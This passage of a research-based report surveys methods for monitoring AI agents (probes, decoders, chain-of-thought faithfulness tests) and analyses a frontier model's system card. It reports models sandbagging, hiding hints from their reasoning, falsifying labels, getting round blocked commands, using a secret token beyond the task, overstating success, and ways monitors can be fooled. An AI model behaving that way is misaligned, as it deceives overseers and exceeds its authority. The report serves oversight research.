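| | Probe on features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| | Probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The feature-based probes predicted the need for a tool much better than guessing. Their accuracy was higher for risk, but only slightly better than always answering "low", because nearly nine in ten calls were low risk. They did recognise 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while always answering "low" would have recognised none.

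Making the probes easier to inspect reduced their accuracy, and the features did not always explain much. The strongest features for predicting high risk included passwords and logins, which makes sense. Those for predicting whether a tool was needed had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". An auditor would learn little from these labels about why an agent skipped a bank check.

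When Tatsat and Shater replayed tasks with GPT-OSS, the agent failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged 258 of these 343 omissions (about 75%). But in the main test, it also predicted a tool call in 23% of the steps that needed none. At that rate, it would have raised roughly 200 false warnings in the replay.

The probe detected the need for a tool about equally often whether or not the agent called one. It therefore seems to detect what the task requires rather than an impending mistake, so the monitoring software has to compare the probe's output with the agent's choice. The conversation itself may contain the same information. Tatsat and Shater give no figures for a language model reading the same text, so their results do not show that hidden states were necessary to find the missed calls.

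The researchers then tried the probes on another benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe still agreed with the correct answer in 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. Agreement on risk fell to 47% and 44%, and using raw activations raised it only to 52% and 53%. In one stock-trading episode, the risk probe gave an 84% probability of high risk to a step that only looked up account information. Tatsat and Shater had used keyword groups to sort tools into risk levels, so the risk probe may have learned associations specific to the first dataset.

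### Reading latent thoughts with the logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled cases. A language model normally scores possible next tokens by rescaling its last hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix, W. The lens applies the same calculation to any hidden vector h and lists the k highest-scoring tokens:

top k tokens of W · norm(h)

This works well with Coconut and CODI because their latent thoughts are last hidden states or closely related to them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested versions of both built on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. One problem involved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for three of Coconut's vectors were, in order, 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes for the crosswords, the minutes for the sudokus and the total.

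Before decoding the vectors, the researchers checked whether the models needed them. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent thoughts, so there was little point in interpreting the vectors. The rest of the study used only grade-school maths problems, where the vectors did affect the answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution for 93% of correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. These rates count numbers from the question as part of the solution. When the inputs to each calculation also had to appear in the vectors, the rates fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly stored results. Expected solutions also appeared for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the matches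 were not just chance.

An operator usually doesn't have the right solution to search for, so the researchers developed a second method, which takes the top number from each vector and looks for a calculation that could have produced it. To test a candidate, they change a number in the question. If there are six crosswords instead of three, the vector that gave 30 should now give 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method confirmed a full chain of steps behind 93% of correct answers when one successful test out of three was enough, and 67% when all three had to succeed. It confirmed chains behind wrong answers much less often, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing chain could serve as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

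These results may not extend to other latent-reasoning models. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may have kept their vectors close to words and numbers. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model reduced the share of confirmed chains by up to 49 percentage points. A model also may not compute every step separately. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) found that CODI struggled with strictly sequential calculations that it could not compress, and that latent-reasoning models often do much of the computation at a late stage. In such cases, no decoder could recover a complete series of steps.

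### Decoders that write sentences

Some decoders are language models trained to explain another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained one to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers, such as which words came just before or after in the text. But in a test on safety tasks cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

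A natural language autoencoder learns without such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation h into a text z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

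which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The Anthropic team first trained both copies on summaries of the text behind each activation. Without this step, the first copy wrote nonsense. The finished decoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The decoded text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. This is useful to someone investigating an agent, who would see from the log only that the answer did not match the tool result.

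The decoders also invent details, such as quotations that do not appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring at several tokens were also more reliable. They recommend using decoded text to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the first copy always writes "approved" when the activation represents "rejected", and the second copy learns to reverse the swap. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the text would mislead readers.

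Denamganaï also tested whether decoded text could distinguish a true description of a conversation from eight similar ones with one or two false details. A score of 0% meant that the monitor gained nothing from the text, and 100% meant perfect ranking. A language model reading the decoded text scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for the other, while one reading the conversation itself scored between 92% and 100%. In another test, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused an answer, but the decoded explanations never mentioned the hint. The lack of any mention of a problem in decoded text is therefore weak evidence that the problem is absent.

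### Information present and information used

A successful probe or decoder shows that information is present in an activation, but the model may not use it. In the arithmetic case, the activations contained traces of both 491 and 492. A probe for the tool's result could have detected 492 reliably even though the model answered 491. Likewise, a probe might detect a mismatched bank account in an invoice agent's activations, while the agent pays because of something else in the supplier's email.

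Researchers have to change something and observe the effect to find out what a model uses, and the conclusions they can draw depend on what they changed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they observed | What a change in the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsat and Shater | Features passed to the probe | The probe's prediction | The probe depends on those features |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | A number in the question | The number decoded from a vector | The vector tracks that step |
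| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The activation inside the model | The model's output | The altered activation can influence the output |

Tatsat and Shater removed ten features from the GPT-OSS activations given to the probe, which reversed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed the prediction in only 1 of 10 cases. The agents ran unchanged, so these tests do not show that the features affect tool calls. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise describe their evidence as correlational. To show that a model relies on a decoded step, they would have to alter the vector and check whether the final answer changed accordingly.

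Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of change with their decoder. They edited the decoded text, rebuilt activations from both the original and the edited version, and calculated the difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's real activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, Claude was writing a couplet that would have ended in "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit theme in the explanation to a mouse theme, and the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This edit might simply have made mouse-related words more likely.

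A second experiment makes that account less plausible. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Even so, steering shows only that an artificial change can affect the output, not how the model reached its original answer.

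### Auditing with and without access to internals

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, which compared what auditors could find with different levels of access to models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify which ones. The auditors had very little success with methods that used only the models' outputs. Probes were more promising, but unrelated quirks in the models caused false alarms, and the auditors lost confidence in the probes.

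Auditors who could also retrain the models restored full performance in every case by training on a single example from the test. But this training also improved some of the honest models, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. Outside evaluators often lack the access that probes and retraining require.

In a different audit, a decoder helped automated auditors find a motive that researchers had planted in a small Claude model, but most attempts still failed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the decoder and in fewer than 3% without it, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals.

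### Relying on internals when the written reasoning thins out

OpenAI's Pachocki expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If they do, demand for these tools will probably grow. The AI Security Institute argues that internal methods could become crucial if written reasoning can no longer be trusted or understood. Probes work even when the model writes nothing, and they can run constantly. Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced a busy server's output by only 0.6% when the probe ran on its own additional processor.

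The main argument against relying on probes and decoders is that they still depend on readable material. Alfano and colleagues took their labels from text, and Anthropic's decoders started from written summaries. If reasoning becomes less readable, developers will have fewer ways to label examples and check explanations. The problem is smaller for facts that a company can verify independently. It can compare two account numbers without knowing what its agent was thinking, but it has no such check for whether the agent found an email suspicious.

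Probes also need maintenance. A new version of a model may represent the same property differently, and a new type of task can make an old probe unreliable, as Ferreira and colleagues found with commonsense probes. Customers of a closed model cannot run or retrain the probe themselves, so they have to rely on the provider. In the personal view of Taylor, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, internal methods can usually find deliberately planted goals today, but current conditions may be unusually easy.

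Unlike probes, decoders can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The decoded text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. However, the decoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long agent trace would be impractical. An operator would first need a probe, a customer complaint or a failed payment to know where to look.

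## When the written reasoning is not what produced the action

Most operators cannot read an agent's activations, so they rely on the text it writes. That text explains an action only if it reflects what caused the action, a property researchers call faithfulness. A chain of thought can be unfaithful even if it is clear and every sentence in it is true.

Suppose the invoice agent has paid 4,200 euros into a fraudster's account, and a clerk reads its reasoning to find out why. The agent may have paid because the email said that the finance director had approved the new account, but written only that the amount matched the purchase order. Or it may have decided to pay as soon as it read the invoice, and written its reasons afterwards. It may also have written steps whose results would not have changed its decision, such as adding up the invoice twice. In all of these cases, the clerk would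 look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Adding a cue

Planted cues, like the hints in the monitoring studies, can also reveal omissions. If a cue changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that biased prompts swayed models that never mentioned the bias (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). A company could run the same test by adding "the finance director has approved this" to half the invoices in a set.

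Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out an influential hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

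Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a clerk who sees only the agent's closing message would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

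Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), object that this test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model has to compress a large computation into a few sentences, so some of it will be missing. In some models, more than half of the chains that the cue test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. More computation also raised the share of hints mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but incomplete reasoning is still a problem for the clerk if it leaves out the email.

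### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether Claude models changed their answers. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. If the invoice agent makes the same payment after someone deletes its comparison of the account numbers, that comparison probably did not determine the payment.

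In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each model's reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. On a set of questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three measures started low and improved together.

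The measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did. A difference near zero means that the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, that model wrote some of its reasoning after it had settled on an answer. Larger models also tended to settle earlier, so a small model might need to deliberate over an invoice while a large one writes out reasoning for an answer it has already reached.

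Some of the text reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction changed a lot. A clerk could therefore take "wait, this account is new" somewhat more seriously than a list of reasons without any backtracking.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests single steps instead of whole chains, and counts a step as necessary if the model needs it to reach its answer. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The low figures may partly reflect easy tasks, since the tasks included grade-school maths and judging the sentiment of short texts, which strong models can often do without written reasoning.

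### Readable steps and important steps

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They define the importance of a step a, written after the text s, as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer when it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after it has written step a. The team estimated both by running 50 continuations from each point. Suppose the invoice agent pays in 30 of 50 continuations before it writes "the email confirms the new account" and in 48 of 50 afterwards. The importance of that step is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. An operator would need simulated tools for this test, because otherwise the continuations could send real payments.

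In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important. The first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. The second, which came later, said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the model's chance of reaching the right answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test on a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps clearly moved the chance by more than 0.1. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the estimates. Trained judges reached roughly half of that ceiling when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. This suggests they are more useful for finding faults than for explaining successes, although the score on wrong answers may have been inflated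 by cases where the model made up the answer in its last step, which are easy to spot.

The measure gives a required step a score of zero if the model would reliably work it out anyway. It is also unclear how cues affect the measure. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the share of a small model's responses that contained any important step fell from 58% to 15% when the prompt included a cue. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, in which the share rose from 15% to 24%.

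AI developers publish evidence that their models' reasoning is legible, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that they define and measure legibility differently. Even a shared measure would show only that a person can follow the text, not that the reasoning in it produced the action.

### When an agent makes up its mind

For agents, the choice that matters is usually whether to act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two open models would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 AUROC for both models on two benchmarks. These early predictions matched the ones at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

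The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed none. The written reasoning often supported the new decision. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music. The altered one reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool, with no sign in its reasoning of what had caused the call.

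Other decisions seem to form later. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that, on a scale where 1 is perfect, a detector for needless tool calls scored 0.083 before Qwen3-4B began to reason and 0.676 at the end. Missed calls were already fairly easy to predict before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that reasoned about whether to intervene decided near the end of its reasoning, while one that answered directly had decided before it began to answer.

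A probe may also read an answer that the model has not decided on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model just before it named a candidate that it would later reject. They could read that candidate with 96.6% accuracy but the final answer with only 22.1%, close to chance, so a probe may just be detecting the next word. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This problem is probably less serious for predictions made before any reasoning, when the tool call is still far off, and it does not affect the steering results.

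### Reasons that do not support the action

An agent may write down sound reasons and then act against them. Yufeng Wang (2026) studied this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using poker, where software can estimate a sensible move. Agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. When they marked that decision explicitly, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted differently 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When a program guessed Haiku's decision from its prose instead, the measured mismatch was 26.4%, because the agent also mentioned options it later rejected. Some apparent unfaithfulness therefore comes from how it is measured.

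The link between the reasons and the decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and stated a rule that required it to raise if that chance was above 0.217, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules of this kind accounted for a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of Haiku's were too cautious, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

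An invoice agent might write "refer changed accounts to a clerk", note that the account has changed, and pay the invoice anyway. If the agent has to put the rule, the facts and the decision in separate fields, a simple program can catch the contradiction. When a decision does follow the stated rule, the program cannot determine whether the rule caused it.

Researchers can also vary the evidence instead of the text. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents may still act when decisive evidence is withheld, and that they respond more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence. An invoice agent with this weakness might stop if the supplier's email contradicted the file, but pay if the bank record were missing.

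### The argument that reasoning is mainly latent

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) considers three explanations for why models do better when they write out their reasoning. If the reasoning happens in the text itself, changing the text's content should change the answer. If the benefit comes from extra computation, meaningless filler should help about as much. If the reasoning happens mainly in hidden states and the text is a partial report, changing those states should change the answer even when the text is missing or unfaithful.

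All three explanations have some support. Extra computation may explain why, on some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of written reasoning when filler replaces it. But it does not explain why adjusting a few particular internal features can improve a model's reasoning without any written steps, or why hidden states sometimes reveal whether an answer is correct before the text does. Wang concludes that latent reasoning should be the default assumption. This conclusion is provisional because many of the studies changed the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

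The exceptions matter most for agents. Wang accepts that written steps can matter again when a system forces the model to break a task into explicit parts, keeps intermediate results outside the model, executes symbolic steps or uses tool plans that people can inspect. For example, payment software could require the agent to submit the account number on the invoice and the one on file, and the software could compare them before releasing any money. The payment would then depend on the written numbers, whatever else happened inside the network. The agent's reasons for consulting one record rather than another could still be hidden.

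### Tasks that cannot be done without writing

An incomplete chain of thought can still expose a failure. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult work, not as a story about its thinking. METR gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a riddle.

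METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. A model plausibly hid both its working and its use of the clue in only three of them. Models often failed to acknowledge the simplest clues, but a language model that read their reasoning still detected about 99% of those cases. Across the whole test, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. METR had prompted the models to use the clues and built the detector to look for this one behaviour, so an operator searching for an unknown fault should expect worse results.

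Later models show the same pattern. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Without mentioning it in their reasoning, all of them followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, by 3 percentage points for the best models and 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the difference from chance was at most 5 points. Similarly, an invoice agent would probably need written steps to reconcile a bill with eleven partial deliveries, but not to accept a claim in an email. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not, so the protection that comes from a model needing to write out its steps has to be measured again for each new model.

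### How training can remove evidence

Suppose a developer rewards the invoice agent with 1 point for completing a payment, and a grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.3 for anything careless. A run in which the agent writes "I haven't checked the account, but I'll pay anyway" earns 0.7. The agent can earn the full point by checking the account or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out takes less work, and training reinforces whichever change comes first. The traces then contain fewer careless statements, and the clerk loses the clearest evidence that the agent pays without checking.

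OpenAI has committed not to put this kind of pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models, and repeats that commitment in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. But in 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders had seen the reasoning during training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, says in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect such grading and ran it on past training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with three models, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

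OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research mostly agrees and says the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining doubt is about statements that a model rarely makes. If a model had revealed a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected runs, and the grader had penalised only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any change in the overall score. Redwood puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

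Ordinary training can also change the written reasoning. In a separate study, Dhoot tested the open model OLMo-3 at successive stages of its training by planting a wrong answer in the question's metadata. After training on example answers, the model concealed this hint in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate rose above 50%, and the model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation arrived at the planted answer. Further training on questions with checkable answers made the model follow the hint less often but barely changed the concealment rate. The study covered one model and one kind of hint, so other training recipes may have different effects.

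### Training for more informative reasoning

Rewarding only checkable answers sometimes improves monitorability without anyone aiming for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured this in two small models using Guan and colleagues' monitorability score. In the first 300 training steps, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 to 0.09. Training on tasks that required the model to follow precise instructions helped most. Monitorability did not reliably improve when problem-solving did.

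The gains also came with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers did not depend more on the reasoning. A monitor can therefore do better even if the written reasoning has not become a more faithful account of what caused the answer.

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues reported on training for monitorability directly. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. For a prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z, each followed by an output o. The reward for one pair is

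reward = [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)] / length of o

where p̄ is the probability of the same output averaged over all the chains the model wrote for that prompt. Suppose the invoice agent refers a case to a clerk. If this one-token action has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5 on average, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the action is equally likely after every chain, the reasoning says nothing about it and the reward is zero.

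An agent could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "good morning" before every risky payment. To prevent this, the method penalises the agent for changing which outputs follow a given chain of reasoning. It also focuses on the least informative chains, and it uses no monitor whose weaknesses the model could learn.

The team tried it on models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One was a coding model whose programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and another was a customer-support model that denied product defects.

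| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of it that a monitor detected | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

False alarms on the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A coding model that the team rewarded for length alone had a detection rate of just 3.9%, so longer reasoning does not explain the gain. In a third model, which had learned to keep its reasoning short, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in text. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%.

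Much of the improvement came from changed behaviour. The coding model's new reasoning led to correct programs more often, and a monitor caught more of the remaining bad ones. This is welcome, but a developer who wants only a clearer view of an agent may also change how it behaves. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. They also expect the method to need a lot of computation for agents that take many steps, because it has to sample and score alternative continuations.

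## A frontier agent that misbehaved less and was harder to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the company's tests, it misbehaved less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning was less useful to monitors. These two findings are hard to separate, because OpenAI relied partly on that reasoning to count the misbehaviour.

### Fewer flags and fewer bad outcomes

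OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes a simulation based on employees' past work with the coding agent Codex. The team took 54,218 tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge compared Astra's simulated turns with the originals and mistook the simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

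A monitor then graded each turn for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Milder flags, for behaviour such as overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although flags for searching for credentials became more common.

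OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results from a computer-use benchmark of misaligned outcomes, meaning outcomes that the user did not want or authorise. Astra scored 2.4% and Sol 22.0%. In the system card's tests in simulated workplaces, the figures were 3.4% and 18.8%. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI used a simpler set-up for the announcement so that it could include other companies' models.

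OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, and customers normally run the models with safeguards. With Auto-review, a second model that can block risky commands, the scores on the announcement's benchmark were 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The gap shrank from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. In the workplace tests, the gap also narrowed for unauthorised transactions, the category closest to a bad invoice payment. Astra made them in 6.8% of cases and Sol in 38.0%. When both models had a policy that told them when to ask for approval, the rates were 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol.

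### Shorter reasoning with less evidence in it

The launch announcement's statement about monitorability rests on tests that told the models to evade monitoring. Astra did better than Sol on these tests, but the system card also reports a decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions. OpenAI measured ordinary conditions with the tests and score from Guan and colleagues. Sol served as the monitor for both models.

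For most reasoning lengths, monitors that read the chain of thought, either alone or with the actions, scored lower on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that read only the actions and final answers scored higher on Astra than on Sol, but still did substantially worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, it scored lower than Sol in almost every test. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and it largely closed for impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence.

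Comparing chains of equal length shows whether Astra's reasoning is less informative per word. Companies that deploy agents usually set the effort level, not the length, so comparing chains at equal effort better reflects what their monitors would face.

Length did not explain everything. On tests of destructive actions, and on health questions that included the patient's own guess, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. The patient's guess shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers mentioned the guess more often than Sol's did, so some of the evidence of its influence appeared in the answer instead of the reasoning.

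Wording also mattered. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate, and attributes much of the gap at short lengths to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, found that its raw reasoning was compressed and contained more unclear phrases, but was generally understandable. Outsiders may see less of the reasoning, because up to 80% of the summaries that the model's public interface should have provided were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI did not finish testing Astra's monitorability as an agent, so its findings come from shorter exercises.

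### How a thinner trace can lower the count

An invoice agent that stops writing "I haven't checked the account" will get fewer flags from a monitor that relies on its reasoning, even if it still skips the check. The same problem affects the Codex simulation, because OpenAI judged misalignment there from the chain of thought.

The expected number of flags is

flags = F × d + H × a

where F is the number of real failures, d is the share of them that the monitor detects, H is the number of harmless runs, and a is the false-alarm rate. A drop in flags can come from a lower F, a lower d or a lower a. Only a lower F means that the agent behaves better.

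Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's severe failures. Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 81 failures. The number of failures represented by Astra's 34 flags would depend on how well the monitor could read Astra.

| Share of Astra's failures detected | Failures behind 34 flags | Compared with Sol's 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 53% fewer |
| 70% | 49 | 40% fewer |
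| 42% | 81 | The same |
| 30% | 113 | 40% more |

Detection would have to fall by more than half to explain the whole improvement. OpenAI describes no independent count of failures in the simulation, so the true detection rates are unknown. Its examples of severe cases all involve conspicuous actions, such as changing a deployment safeguard or turning off approval for a recurring agent. A monitor that also checked the tool calls could catch many of these without the reasoning. But destructive actions were one of the two areas where Astra's reasoning stayed less informative at every length. The drop in milder flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour, since a monitor can hardly recognise concealed uncertainty unless the agent writes that it was uncertain.

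Fewer false alarms could also account for part of the drop. In the impossible coding tasks, some of Sol's honest runs looked suspicious because its reasoning mentioned temporary hacks that it later removed. An agent that writes less gives a monitor fewer such passages to misread. This could matter because severe flags are so rare, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 27 flags in 54,218 tasks.

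OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved better because it recognised the simulation as a test. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this check relies on the models' reasoning text, so it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without writing that it had.

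### Results that rest on actions

Several other tests in the system card measure what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote beforehand. The first two rows of the table depend on the agent's reasoning, and the rest depend on actions or outcomes.

| Test | What OpenAI or its partner counted | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex simulation | Severe flags | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Contact with other agents | Speculation about it in the reasoning | 43% | Under 4% |
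| Blocked command | Attempts to retry or get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warning in the environment | Attempts to get round the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Off-limits target in a hacking exercise | Substantial attacks on the target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, no approval policy | Misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Message board with improper instructions | Runs that followed the instructions | 52% | 0% |
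| Data labelling | Runs with falsified labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran the labelling test. Other tests were based on final messages. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. A shorter chain of thought cannot produce these differences, and OpenAI built the tests that used blocked commands and warnings after finishing Astra's training. Astra therefore probably did misbehave less than Sol. The size of the difference in everyday coding, which the simulation was meant to estimate, is less certain.

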